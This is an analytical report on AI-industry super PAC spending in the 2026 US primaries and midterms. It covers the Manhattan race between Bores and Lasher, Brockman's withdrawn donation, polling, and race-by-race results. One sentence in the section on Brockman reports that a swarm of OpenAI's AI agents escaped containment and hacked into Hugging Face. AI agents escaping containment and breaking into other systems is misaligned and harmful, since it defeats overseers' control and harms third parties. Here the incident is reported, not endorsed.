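The $27 million in Rogelberg's headline also includes money from other groups that wanted stronger AI rules. You Can Push Back, the super PAC that Larsen set up, would account for $3.3 million of the difference. The headline attributes the whole sum to "Anthropic and OpenAI", but both companies deny paying for campaigns, and Larsen's money was his own. NPR's broadest figure, more than $29 million, covers AI and technology groups generally.

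Campbell and Wuthmann count more than $39 million in total outside spending, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, who paid for a super PAC supporting Lasher, his former aide. With Bloomberg's money included, the contest looks more even than it does from AI money alone. Outside groups spent $18 million to $19 million promoting Bores, and about $18 million either promoting Lasher or attacking Bores, although the attacks could also have helped Schlossberg and Conway.

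### Lasher's victory

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores had 35%, Schlossberg 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and Conway 6%, with nearly all the votes counted.

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an unusual interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He had also suggested during the campaign that Bores would be beholden to the part of the technology industry that supported him, according to Fortune (2026). Public First's money was meant to help Bores, but it gave Lasher a line of attack against him, much as it had given Nida Allam one in Durham.

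Lasher also opposed Leading the Future's agenda. Besides co-sponsoring the RAISE Act, he supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. The network had spent $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, but voters nominated another supporter of the RAISE Act. Although the two men differed little on AI policy, Lasher may be less of a problem for the industry because he has not made AI his main subject and is close to Hochul, who weakened the act and stood beside him on election night.

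### Did the attacks hurt Bores or help him?

People who followed the race have suggested that the attacks beat Bores, that they made him famous, or that Lasher would have won regardless. These ideas can be partly tested against the polls, though several of the polls came from groups with a stake in the result.

| Poll | Date | Lasher | Bores | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
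| Leading the Future | Early 2026 | 6% | 11% | 23% | 13% | – |
| Dream NYC, which supported Bores | Late February | 19% | 20% | 18% | – | 30% |
| Conway's campaign | 25 February to 2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Hart Research Associates | March | 14% | 19% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| Honan | April | 28% | 19% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| Emerson College Polling | 16 to 17 May | 22% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
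| AARP, voters aged 50 and over | 27 May to 1 June | 32% | 21% | – | – | – |
| Result | 23 June | 39% | 35% | 11% | 6% | |

The early figures come from three sources. The local newspaper West Side Spirit reported Leading the Future's poll in *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*. *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* covered Dream NYC's poll, and City & State (2026) covered Conway's. The later figures come from Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) and *Polling Results* (Honan, 2026), a memo for a group interested in rebuilding Penn Station. Emerson College Polling (2026) ran the May survey, whose results appear in *Poll on NY-10 Congress primary has Lander leading Goldman by wide margin*. AARP (2026), the organisation for older Americans, commissioned the last survey.

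Poll sponsors tended to get results they liked. Conway got his best result in his own campaign's poll, and Bores led only in the poll sponsored by his supporters. Small changes from one pollster's survey to another's mean very little.

Bores's support never fell in the polls during the attacks. The best evidence that they hurt him is that he stayed at 19% or 20% from March to mid-May, while Lasher moved ahead. But Bores then gained 15 points in five weeks, while Leading the Future was still spending against him and his allies were spending much more in his favour. Lasher gained 17 points over the same period. Bores lost by four points, and without the attacks he might have gained more, perhaps enough to win.

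Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He may be right, but the earliest of these polls date from early 2026, when the ads were already running, so they can't be used to check his claim. Bores said the ads were helping people recognise his name. NPR wrote that the many ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile.

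Hart's poll offers some support for this. Bores trailed Schlossberg among all voters, but among those familiar with all four main candidates he led with 38%, against 24% for Lasher and 16% for Schlossberg. Getting better known would probably have helped him, even after three months of attack ads. (People who can identify four primary candidates in March follow politics unusually closely, so other voters might not have reacted the same way.)

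On the other hand, Lasher rose at least as much, though no one from the AI industry attacked him. The two men were tied at 11% in the Conway campaign's poll. By June, Lasher had gained 28 points and Bores 24. Any serious candidate might have made much of Bores's gain once voters started paying attention and lost interest in the celebrities. The attacks probably helped him more by bringing in allies, who spent over twice as much as his attackers. Public First would have had much less reason to put $13 million into an open seat in Manhattan if its rival had stayed out.

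Lasher trailed Schlossberg in three of the four polls before April and also trailed Bores in three, although Nadler had endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026). From late April he led in every poll here. He had the usual advantages of a well-connected candidate: support from Nadler and Hochul, Bloomberg's money, and what NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* describes as a campaign about housing, affordability and his long history in Democratic politics. Older voters in particular preferred him, by 11 points in AARP's poll.

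Lasher's strength is therefore enough to explain the result, even if the attacks did not work. It is much harder to say whether Bores would have come closer to winning if both AI networks had stayed away, because the attacks, the publicity and the effort to rescue him all happened at once. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, an NPR report from after the vote, called it unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt his chances. That seems fairer than NPR's other judgement, that the ads mainly raised his profile.

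### How each side described the night

Bores presented the defeat as a failure for Leading the Future. He said in a statement that a "handful of oligarchs" had tried to make people afraid to stand up to them and had instead learned "how ready people are to push back".

Calvin agreed, telling Axios that the backlash had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also thought it remarkable that Leading the Future had not celebrated, and took its silence as a sign that the network knew it had not caused Bores's defeat.

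Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A simpler explanation for this restraint than Calvin's is that Leading the Future had little to celebrate, even if its ads had worked. Lasher supported the same state law as Bores and had just told both sides to leave him alone.

Public First did not get the result it had spent money on either. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that its backers had hoped to claim credit for electing "a vocal AI regulation champion". But donations to its nonprofit surged around the primary, which suggests that the fight in Manhattan did not hurt its fundraising.

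### A state senate race in Utah

On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his race for the state senate after months of criticising AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop a bill on AI transparency, and he told Axios that he would keep working on the same issues in the senate. Fiefia, in a Republican state, and Bores, in a very Democratic district, had both sponsored state AI rules and campaigned against the people who opposed them. Fiefia's win makes it harder to argue that this message loses elections, even for a Republican at odds with a Republican White House. But it is a weaker test than Manhattan, because Axios reports no advertising campaign against him on the scale of the one against Bores. In another Utah race that day, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make a huge proposed data centre a central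 issue against Congressman Blake Moore, who had not opposed the project, but Moore won.

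## July to October 2026: donors step back and the money moves to safe seats

In July 2026 both networks seemed ready to spend much more. Leading the Future had ended June with $31.5 million in its own account, after sending another $20 million to its two arms. Axios wrote that "the biggest spending may lie ahead", and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the money would go towards "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". A CNBC analysis, republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026), called the $44 million that the two networks had spent by then an "early taste" of how they would use the $200 million they said they had raised.

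Public First's three super PACs had only about $2.1 million between them at the end of June, but the nonprofit that funds them had just announced raising $80 million and could send them more at any time. Axios took the announcement as a sign that the contest between the two sides was becoming more even.

The heavier spending did not come. The networks had spent about $45 million by early July, and they spent only about $6 million more on the remaining summer primaries. By 26 October, eight days before the election, they had spent $8.5 million on the general election.

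### Brockman's second gift

By July, Leading the Future had already lost a $25 million gift, though the public did not know it. The network had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million in all, and in February it told The New York Times that it expected the second half by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money did not arrive in that quarter or the next. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September.

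Brockman cited the effect on the company as his reason, writing that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction for its employees. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, he added that he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it". He did not say that he had changed his mind about AI regulation, but he had told The Wall Street Journal in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

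OpenAI's employees seem to have had a lot to do with it. The Journal reported that some of them saw the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and begins its account on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of the post in which OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Brockman's message followed ten days later. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC founded to oppose Leading the Future.

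Brockman stopped giving before two events that might otherwise explain his decision. He wrote to staff about 12 days before Alex Bores lost in Manhattan, and before OpenAI admitted in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack caused a public outcry and may have made him less likely to reconsider.

The $140 million that the network announced in April had probably included the missing $25 million.

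Other donors were also holding back. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In October Jay Carney, who works for the investor Ron Conway, said that Conway regretted giving to the network. Conway, a major Democratic donor, had already fallen out with Fairshake in 2024.

### Altman's criticism and the White House agreement

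On 5 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the AI industry's spending on midterm candidates was plainly not working. According to *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), InoSMI's Russian translation of the interview, Altman said he understood why people had such a negative view of AI and doubted that putting money into politics would improve it. He thought the industry should address people's concerns, and that many in the industry did not understand the situation. He also tried to distance OpenAI from the investors who were paying to block strict rules, including through Leading the Future.

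Charles (2026) put this more strongly in the headline *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. Altman was discussing whether political money makes people like AI, which most of the networks' ads had never tried to do. He offered no evidence about whether the ads had helped to elect anyone. He also risked little by criticizing the network, since OpenAI says it never gave the network anything and his own employees were likely to welcome the criticism.

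OpenAI's position on regulation had moved closer to Anthropic's by then. In September Altman had backed Dario Amodei's call for the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI was also supporting two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI developers, Yildirim reports. But Altman said in the interview that a significant gap remained between the companies on AI rules, and that the technology's benefits justify accepting "some bad things happening" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

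In the week before the interview, Brockman and five other technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on behalf of their companies. They promised to work with "independent auditors" and to make sure their AI systems did not hack into other systems. Rozen's (2026) *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, published by Reuters on 21 October, contrasts this agreement with Brockman's political giving. Leading the Future, the group he funds, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and it was spending millions to influence at least 48 House and Senate races. Its candidates included Andy Barr of Kentucky, who wants Congress to block state AI laws. It also backed Julia Letlow, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, and Amanda McKinney, a House candidate in Washington state, who both say they oppose "heavy-handed"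 regulation.

Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Rozen that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment on his donations. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Hunt said the network wanted members of Congress who would work together on a "strong, responsible" national framework.

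Signing the agreement did not strictly contradict the gift, because someone can sincerely make a voluntary promise while opposing a law that would require the same thing. Brockman had also given the money a year earlier and could hardly take it back. But he never announced that he had stopped giving, so Leading the Future went through most of the campaign with the apparent support of OpenAI's president. The audit bills could become a bigger problem for him. If the members of Congress whom the network helped elect vote against them, his money will have helped elect opponents of his own company's position.

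### The Intercept's count

Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, published on 29 October, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge used spending figures from FEC records and independent ratings of how competitive each race was. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October. Public First had spent nothing on it until a few days before that date, then spent $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary.

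| Where the two networks spent | Approximate amount | Share of direct spending |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $50.7 million | 86% |
| General election, safe seats | $5.5 million | 9% |
| General election, contested races | $3 million | 5% |

The split between safe and contested seats in this table follows from the 5% figure, so it is only approximate.

The 5% is a share of everything the networks spent, including on the primaries. Sledge notes that most of the primary money went to races where the outcome was in doubt, so the networks were not generally avoiding close contests. They spent little on the November election, and about a third of that went to contested races.

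Even that third depended heavily on one candidate. Leading the Future had put 31% of its general-election money, about $2.3 million, into races that FiftyPlusOne, an elections analytics site, rated competitive. All of it was for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. (The network had supported Lindsey Graham there in the spring.) If the site had rated South Carolina safe, Leading the Future's share would have been zero, and the combined share for both networks would have been about 1%.

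Most of the rest went to candidates who were very likely to win anyway. Hashim and Irwin found that most of the about $4.65 million the network spent in the month before 16 October went to uncompetitive races. The network spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. He was an odd choice for a network that wants light regulation, because he co-sponsors a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's podcast *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), recorded just before the vote, that the companies' goal might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since having a few members who can block a bill may be as useful as having members who can pass one.

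The count covers only direct spending on races, so it excludes gifts from one super PAC to another. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, who was running for Congress in San Francisco. That is almost three times the $1.1 million in Sledge's figures. The count also excludes the nonprofits' issue advertising and anything the networks spent in the last week. Even with Public First's $3 million included, the networks spent less than a quarter as much on the general election as on the primaries.

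By autumn, candidates, parties and outside groups had spent more than $4 billion on advertising in House and Senate races, according to The Intercept. The networks' $8.5 million was roughly 0.2% of that total.

Leading the Future still had plenty of money. The Intercept put its network's cash at $34 million, while Hashim and Irwin said "over $20m". The lower figure may mainly cover the parent super PAC, which had taken in about $75.5 million and, according to Koltai, paid out about $52 million. That would leave roughly $23.5 million. The higher figure probably includes cash held by the super PAC's arms.

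### The Data for Progress poll

In October, Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, released a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had supported that candidate. In the poll, AI money hurt candidates more than money from AIPAC did, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026).

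Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll. Its strategy is to tell voters which candidates Leading the Future supports, so it benefits if donors and candidates believe that such support is harmful. That interest doesn't make the numbers wrong. With more than 3,000 respondents, the random error is only about two percentage points, and no plausible sampling problem would turn three-quarters into a minority. The poll's bigger weakness is what its question measured.

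Asking people whether some fact would make them "less likely" to support a candidate invites them to express disapproval, and they give up nothing by doing so. A Republican in Ohio may dislike AI money and still vote for the Republican who has it, because the alternative is a Democrat. Other respondents would never have voted for the candidate. So the result does not mean that a candidate with AI money would lose three-quarters of their voters, or even a tenth.

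The result also depends on voters knowing about the money, which the networks' own ads rarely made clear. It is more relevant where an opponent pays to tell them, as Guardrails Alliance was doing. The group had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and had just announced $1.65 million in new donations.

The phrase "AI super PAC" is also vague. Many respondents probably pictured an industry group that wants fewer rules, but Public First, which wants more rules, also fits the description. The poll cannot show whether voters would mind Public First's support less. A better test would be to describe the same candidates to everyone, tell only a random half about the AI money, and compare how the two halves said they would vote.

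Independent surveys support the poll's general picture of public opinion. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view, in a poll published the same day as the Common Dreams article. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found a similar trend on data centres in July. But when Emerson asked likely voters for their top issue, the leading answers were threats to democracy, the economy, immigration and health care, so even people strongly opposed to AI or data centres may vote on other issues.

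### Why the networks held back

Sledge and the people he interviewed thought that public anger had driven the networks out of close races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and AI systems that might take people's jobs. There is good evidence that openly supporting candidates had become harder. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged their party's leaders to reject money from Leading the Future. In October, Tomorrow Together, a new super PAC in favour of AI safeguards, announced $4 million in spending. Late that month, Democrats were attacking Republican incumbents in four swing districts over AI in a $4 million campaign (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*).

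Anger would also explain the preference for safe seats. A candidate in a close race might lose votes if an opponent publicised the AI money, but a Republican who will win by 30 points can ignore that. The network can still expect some goodwill from that candidate in January.

This explanation fits Public First less well. The group was calling for the kind of rules that polls suggested voters wanted, yet it spent even less than its rival on the general election. Perhaps it feared that voters would not tell AI groups apart, as Nida Allam's attacks in Durham had suggested. It may also have spent much of its campaign budget on Bores, though outsiders can't check this. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told The Intercept that the group was still trying to support "strong advocates for AI regulation", and that Leading the Future was the one "going dark".

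The loss of donors alone does not explain much. Leading the Future chose not to spend $34 million, several times what it had put into the general election. But a group that doubts it will get more money has a reason to save what it has, and Fairshake had also kept a large reserve after 2024. Hashim expects Leading the Future to regroup and return with a more partisan plan in 2028.

The networks may also have planned to spend mainly in primaries, where advertising is cheaper per voter. A group that needs votes from both parties has good reason to stay out of races that could decide which party controls Congress. Conway's break with Fairshake showed that taking sides could lose a group its supporters. In July, Hunt spoke of a "deep bench" of champions, which fits a strategy of filling safe seats at least as well as one of winning close races.

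But other evidence suggests that the networks had expected to do more in November. In April, Axios reported that AI super PACs were "laying the groundwork for competitive races", and Fairshake had spent heavily on the close Senate race in Ohio. If a network had meant to stop after the primaries, it would not have needed another $25 million from Brockman or had so much money left at the end of October.

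Leading the Future probably always meant to spend most of its money in primaries, then cut its autumn spending further than planned because its support had become a liability for candidates in close races. Neither network has confirmed this. Bot Mutiny notes that the explanations for the retreat came from outside observers and rivals, several of whom had campaigned against the industry's spending and were glad to see less of it.

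## November 2026: the results, race by race

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. They took Senate seats from Republicans in states as conservative as Kansas and South Carolina.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Molly White's tracker, as cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future spent $37.6 million in 50 races, according to Citation Needed. Public First had spent $23.3 million in 14 races by 22 October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The remaining $18 million or so came from smaller groups and any later spending by Public First.

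### South Carolina

The AI groups spent more on Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, than on any other candidate in a close November race. She had been a senator only since July, when Governor Henry McMaster appointed her, at President Trump's urging, to finish the term of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. He had won the Republican primary in June. More than ten groups advertised for him, including American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, which spent $305,000, according to AdImpact.

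Republicans then needed a new candidate for November and held a special primary in August. Graham was new to politics, and told a rally she was "guilty as charged" of not being a politician, according to Michigan Public's *Sen. Darline Graham wins GOP nomination for U.S. Senate in South Carolina* (2026). Trump endorsed her, and AP's *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham* reports that his super PAC spent about $827,000 on the last day of the runoff. She beat Ralph Norman, a member of the House, on 25 August.

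Her Democratic opponent, a doctor named Annie Andrews, attacked Graham for saying in the Republican primary debates that "we need to build data centers". By late September Andrews's campaign had built a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), which quoted another of Graham's remarks, "I just said I'm for data centers." It also said that a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million on Graham, and that the PAC's donors included OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

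The website was right about the money and the donors but less reliable on Graham's record. It claimed that one of her first acts as a senator was to support a bill with nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centres. The linked article was about Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill, which Congress passed a year before she took office.

Other Democrats adopted the nickname. Government That Works PAC, which supports Democratic Senate candidates, ran an ad that ended "Data Center Darline—she'll put their needs ahead of yours." It also claimed that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign", according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). That claim was imprecise, because super PACs cannot give money to campaigns.

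Leading the Future put millions more into the race after its first million had become a campaign issue. In early October American Mission had spent $1.19 million on Graham, according to Citation Needed. By the end of the month Rouhandeh counted $4.5 million from groups that promote AI, more than three times what they had spent on any other candidate. Some of it came from Building the Future, the network's new data-centre committee. Leading the Future may have thought that the damage was done and that Graham needed the help, since a New York Times/Siena poll of 28 October had the candidates tied at 48%.

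Published totals for the race vary:

- White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million.
- Sataua, writing on the same day, gives $4,801,981 and names both American Mission and Building the Future.
- The tracker's count in early December was $5.2 million.

All three figures come from White's own data, so they most likely differ because of when the groups filed their reports. Super PACs were filing new reports every day in the last weeks, and Building the Future began advertising only in mid-October. A count that was a few days old, or that missed some of the new committee's reports, would have been lower. All three totals include what the network spent on Graham in the August runoff.

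Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%. She campaigned on data centres, but in a statement to Newsweek before the vote she also talked about the cost of living, health care and ending the war.

### Races for the House

Public First was on the winning side in Colorado's 8th district, where Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans. According to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), Rutinel had sponsored the country's first comprehensive AI bill. The bill became the state law on AI discrimination that Trump's executive order singled out.

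Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent $977,000 to help Rutinel win the primary. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, almost all of it in the last two weeks. By 22 October the network had spent a total of $838,300 opposing Republicans, $740,300 of it against a candidate in Florida. White adds that the other AI super PACs probably don't see Rutinel's victory as a shared one.

North Carolina's 1st district was the clearest case of one AI group working against another's candidate. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to support Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary, which she won in the spring. In the autumn, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her. Buckhout conceded to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, who led by about 50.1% to 46.8%.

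Public First's candidate also lost in Alabama's 2nd district. The group spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary, and new boundaries favoured his party, but the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, won re-election. Crypto groups, which had helped elect Figures in 2024, spent more than $200,000 this time against him and for Marques.

The two networks also nominally opposed each other in Florida's 25th district. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 (CNBC reported $310,000) supporting the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican arm spent $857,000 supporting his challenger, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won 51.5% to 46.4%.

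But Public First seems to have spent its money there on the Republican primary. It also spent $740,300 against another Republican, Daniel Franzese, and its total for Singer was the same after the election as on 22 October. Sledge found that the network had spent nothing on the general election until about that date. Public First wanted Singer to be the Republican nominee, and there is no sign that it tried to defeat Moskowitz.

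### Races that were too close to call on the night

The race in Montana's 1st district was one of several still open on the morning of 4 November. Aaron Flint, the Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in the primary, conceded to Sam Forstag, a Democrat who led 51.5% to 45.7%. Decision Desk HQ, which projects election results, had called the race for Forstag, but the Associated Press had not. Sataua found $590,428 of spending for Flint in FEC filings. That is less than the $877,000 Wieder had reported in the summer, and neither article explains the difference.

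Democratic incumbent Jimmy Gomez lost to a progressive challenger in California's 34th district. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an *In These Times* opinion piece by two community organisers, calls Gomez "pro-tech" and quotes a description of the race as an "AI proxy battle". Guardrails Alliance had announced ads in California, Montana, North Carolina and Arizona against candidates of both parties, so Gomez was probably one of its targets.

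Bill Huizenga, a Republican in Michigan's 4th district, also lost. His race mattered more to the crypto industry, which had supported him.

### Races for the Senate

Public First's other success was in Nebraska. Its Republican arm spent $262,000 to $275,000, depending on the count, supporting Senator Pete Ricketts in his primary. In November Ricketts beat Dan Osborn, an independent, 50.3% to 43.7%. Public First can claim very little of the credit, since Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election.

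A conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future, which is not one of the committees in either network, supported Republicans in four other Senate races and lost them all. It spent:

- just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, who lost to Abdul El-Sayed;
- $810,000 on Susan Collins, the long-serving incumbent in Maine, who lost to Troy Jackson;
- $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, who lost to Josh Turek;
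- about $81,000 on Roger Marshall in Kansas, who lost to Adam Hamilton.

Unlike most of the networks' ads, the group's ad in Kansas was about AI. It promoted the technology and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit".

Michigan voters heard more about AI than voters in most states. El-Sayed wanted a new cabinet-level agency to regulate it and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Curi, he called AI the most important issue of the election, and Guardrails Alliance supported him. He won a competitive state with strict AI rules as a main theme, though he also talked often about jobs and the cost of living.

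### The results side by side

White's tracker counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or leaning towards one party. It uses Cook's ratings from 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. Most of the races in the table meet that definition. For Florida's 25th and Montana's 1st districts, the table relies on Sataua, who lists them among the most competitive races.

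| Race | Group | Sum | Side taken | Rating before the vote | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million to $5.2 million | For Graham (R) | Toss-up or lean | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 or $877,000 | For Flint (R) | Competitive | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | For Buckhout (R) | Toss-up or lean | Lost |
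| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 | For Moskowitz (D) | Competitive | Won |
| Florida 25th | Public First | $857,000, apparently in the primary | For Singer (R) | Competitive | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | For Marques (R) | Toss-up or lean | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 | Against Evans (R) | Toss-up or lean | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | About $263,000, in the primary | For Ricketts (R) | Toss-up or lean | Won |
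| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back | $977,000, in the primary | For Rutinel (D) | Toss-up or lean | Won |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Against Buckhout (R) | Toss-up or lean | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million | For Rogers (R) | Toss-up or lean | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | For Collins (R) | Toss-up or lean | Lost |
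| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | For Hinson (R) | Toss-up or lean | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | For Marshall (R) | Toss-up or lean | Lost |

Leading the Future won one of its four races here, and Public First won two of four. Over 90% of Leading the Future's spending on these races went to the losing side, compared with roughly two-thirds of Public First's. The two smaller groups that wanted stronger rules won both of their races.

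These records strongly reflect the party of the candidates each group backed. Every candidate in the table who lost with an AI group's support was a Republican, in a year when Republicans lost almost every close race. Ricketts was the only Republican who won with such support. A group that had chosen Democrats at random in these races would have done well, so the table is little evidence of which side's views on AI voters preferred.

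Leading the Future was more exposed to a bad year for Republicans. Over the whole cycle, it spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats and $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a Democrat. By 22 October, Public First had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans, but $13.2 million of the Democratic money went to Bores. Excluding that money, it also favored Republicans, spending more than twice as much supporting them as Democrats.

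The table leaves out safe seats, where most of Leading the Future's candidates were running in November. The group had spent $1.1 million on one of them, the New York Democrat Ritchie Torres. He won easily, and the tracker recorded the result at 9:15 on election night (White, in *Election results*). Leading the Future spent about $10 million in total on the general election, according to Wired (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

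Executives and employees of AI companies also gave directly to candidates of both parties, within the legal limits. Citation Needed's list of races without AI super PAC spending shows $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. In North Carolina's Senate race, AI donors gave $99,500 to the winner, Roy Cooper, and $37,000 to Michael Whatley, who lost. The largest sum on the list, $231,300, went to Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska who lost his race.

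### The crypto industry's separate record

Several reports after the election combined AI money with crypto money. White's headline figure of $250 million covers both industries, and so does the finding that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

Most of the $74.7 million came from crypto groups. They spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. AI super PACs backed the losing side in six of the nine races and spent about $7 million on those six.

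Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, spent heavily in Ohio, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Rouhandeh found that groups sceptical of AI spent more against Jon Husted, Brown's Republican opponent, than against anyone else.

A Fairshake spokesman told a crypto newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Most of those 10 wins were in primaries. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to backing losing candidates.

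### How the networks described the night

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. This fairly describes what happened to Graham, Flint and Buckhout, and to Alliance for a Better Future's four candidates, but it leaves out Public First's losses in Alabama and Florida and the $13 million or more it had spent on Bores. Public First also treated the AI industry as its opponent, although Anthropic employees had given its super PACs about $3.2 million, including nearly $1 million from one member of the company's technical staff.

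Ten days after the vote, White wrote that the AI and crypto industries' public statements did not reveal how much of their money had gone to losing candidates in races where it could have mattered. White wrote that the industries' super PACs "went undefeated in races they were always going to win". Leading the Future could therefore claim a high overall success rate, as Fairshake did, even though Leading the Future lost three of the four close races listed above. Curi had predicted on election day that the AI groups would be "quick to claim victories" and "explain away losses".

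The Democrats' own campaigns had used the subject widely. Tech Oversight Project found messages about holding technology companies to account in paid ads in 136 races for Congress and governor, and cites estimates of about $60 million in spending. From 2020 to 2024, it had found only two ads by Democrats or their allies that mentioned the big technology companies. The group argues that campaigns test messages in polls before paying to air them, so 136 campaigns must have found that this one worked. The ads are reasonable evidence of what campaign staff believed, but the count includes ads about billionaires and tax breaks as well as AI, and Tech Oversight Project wants Democrats to keep attacking the industry.

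### The votes on data centres

On the same day, local voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. They voted against data centres in 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio.

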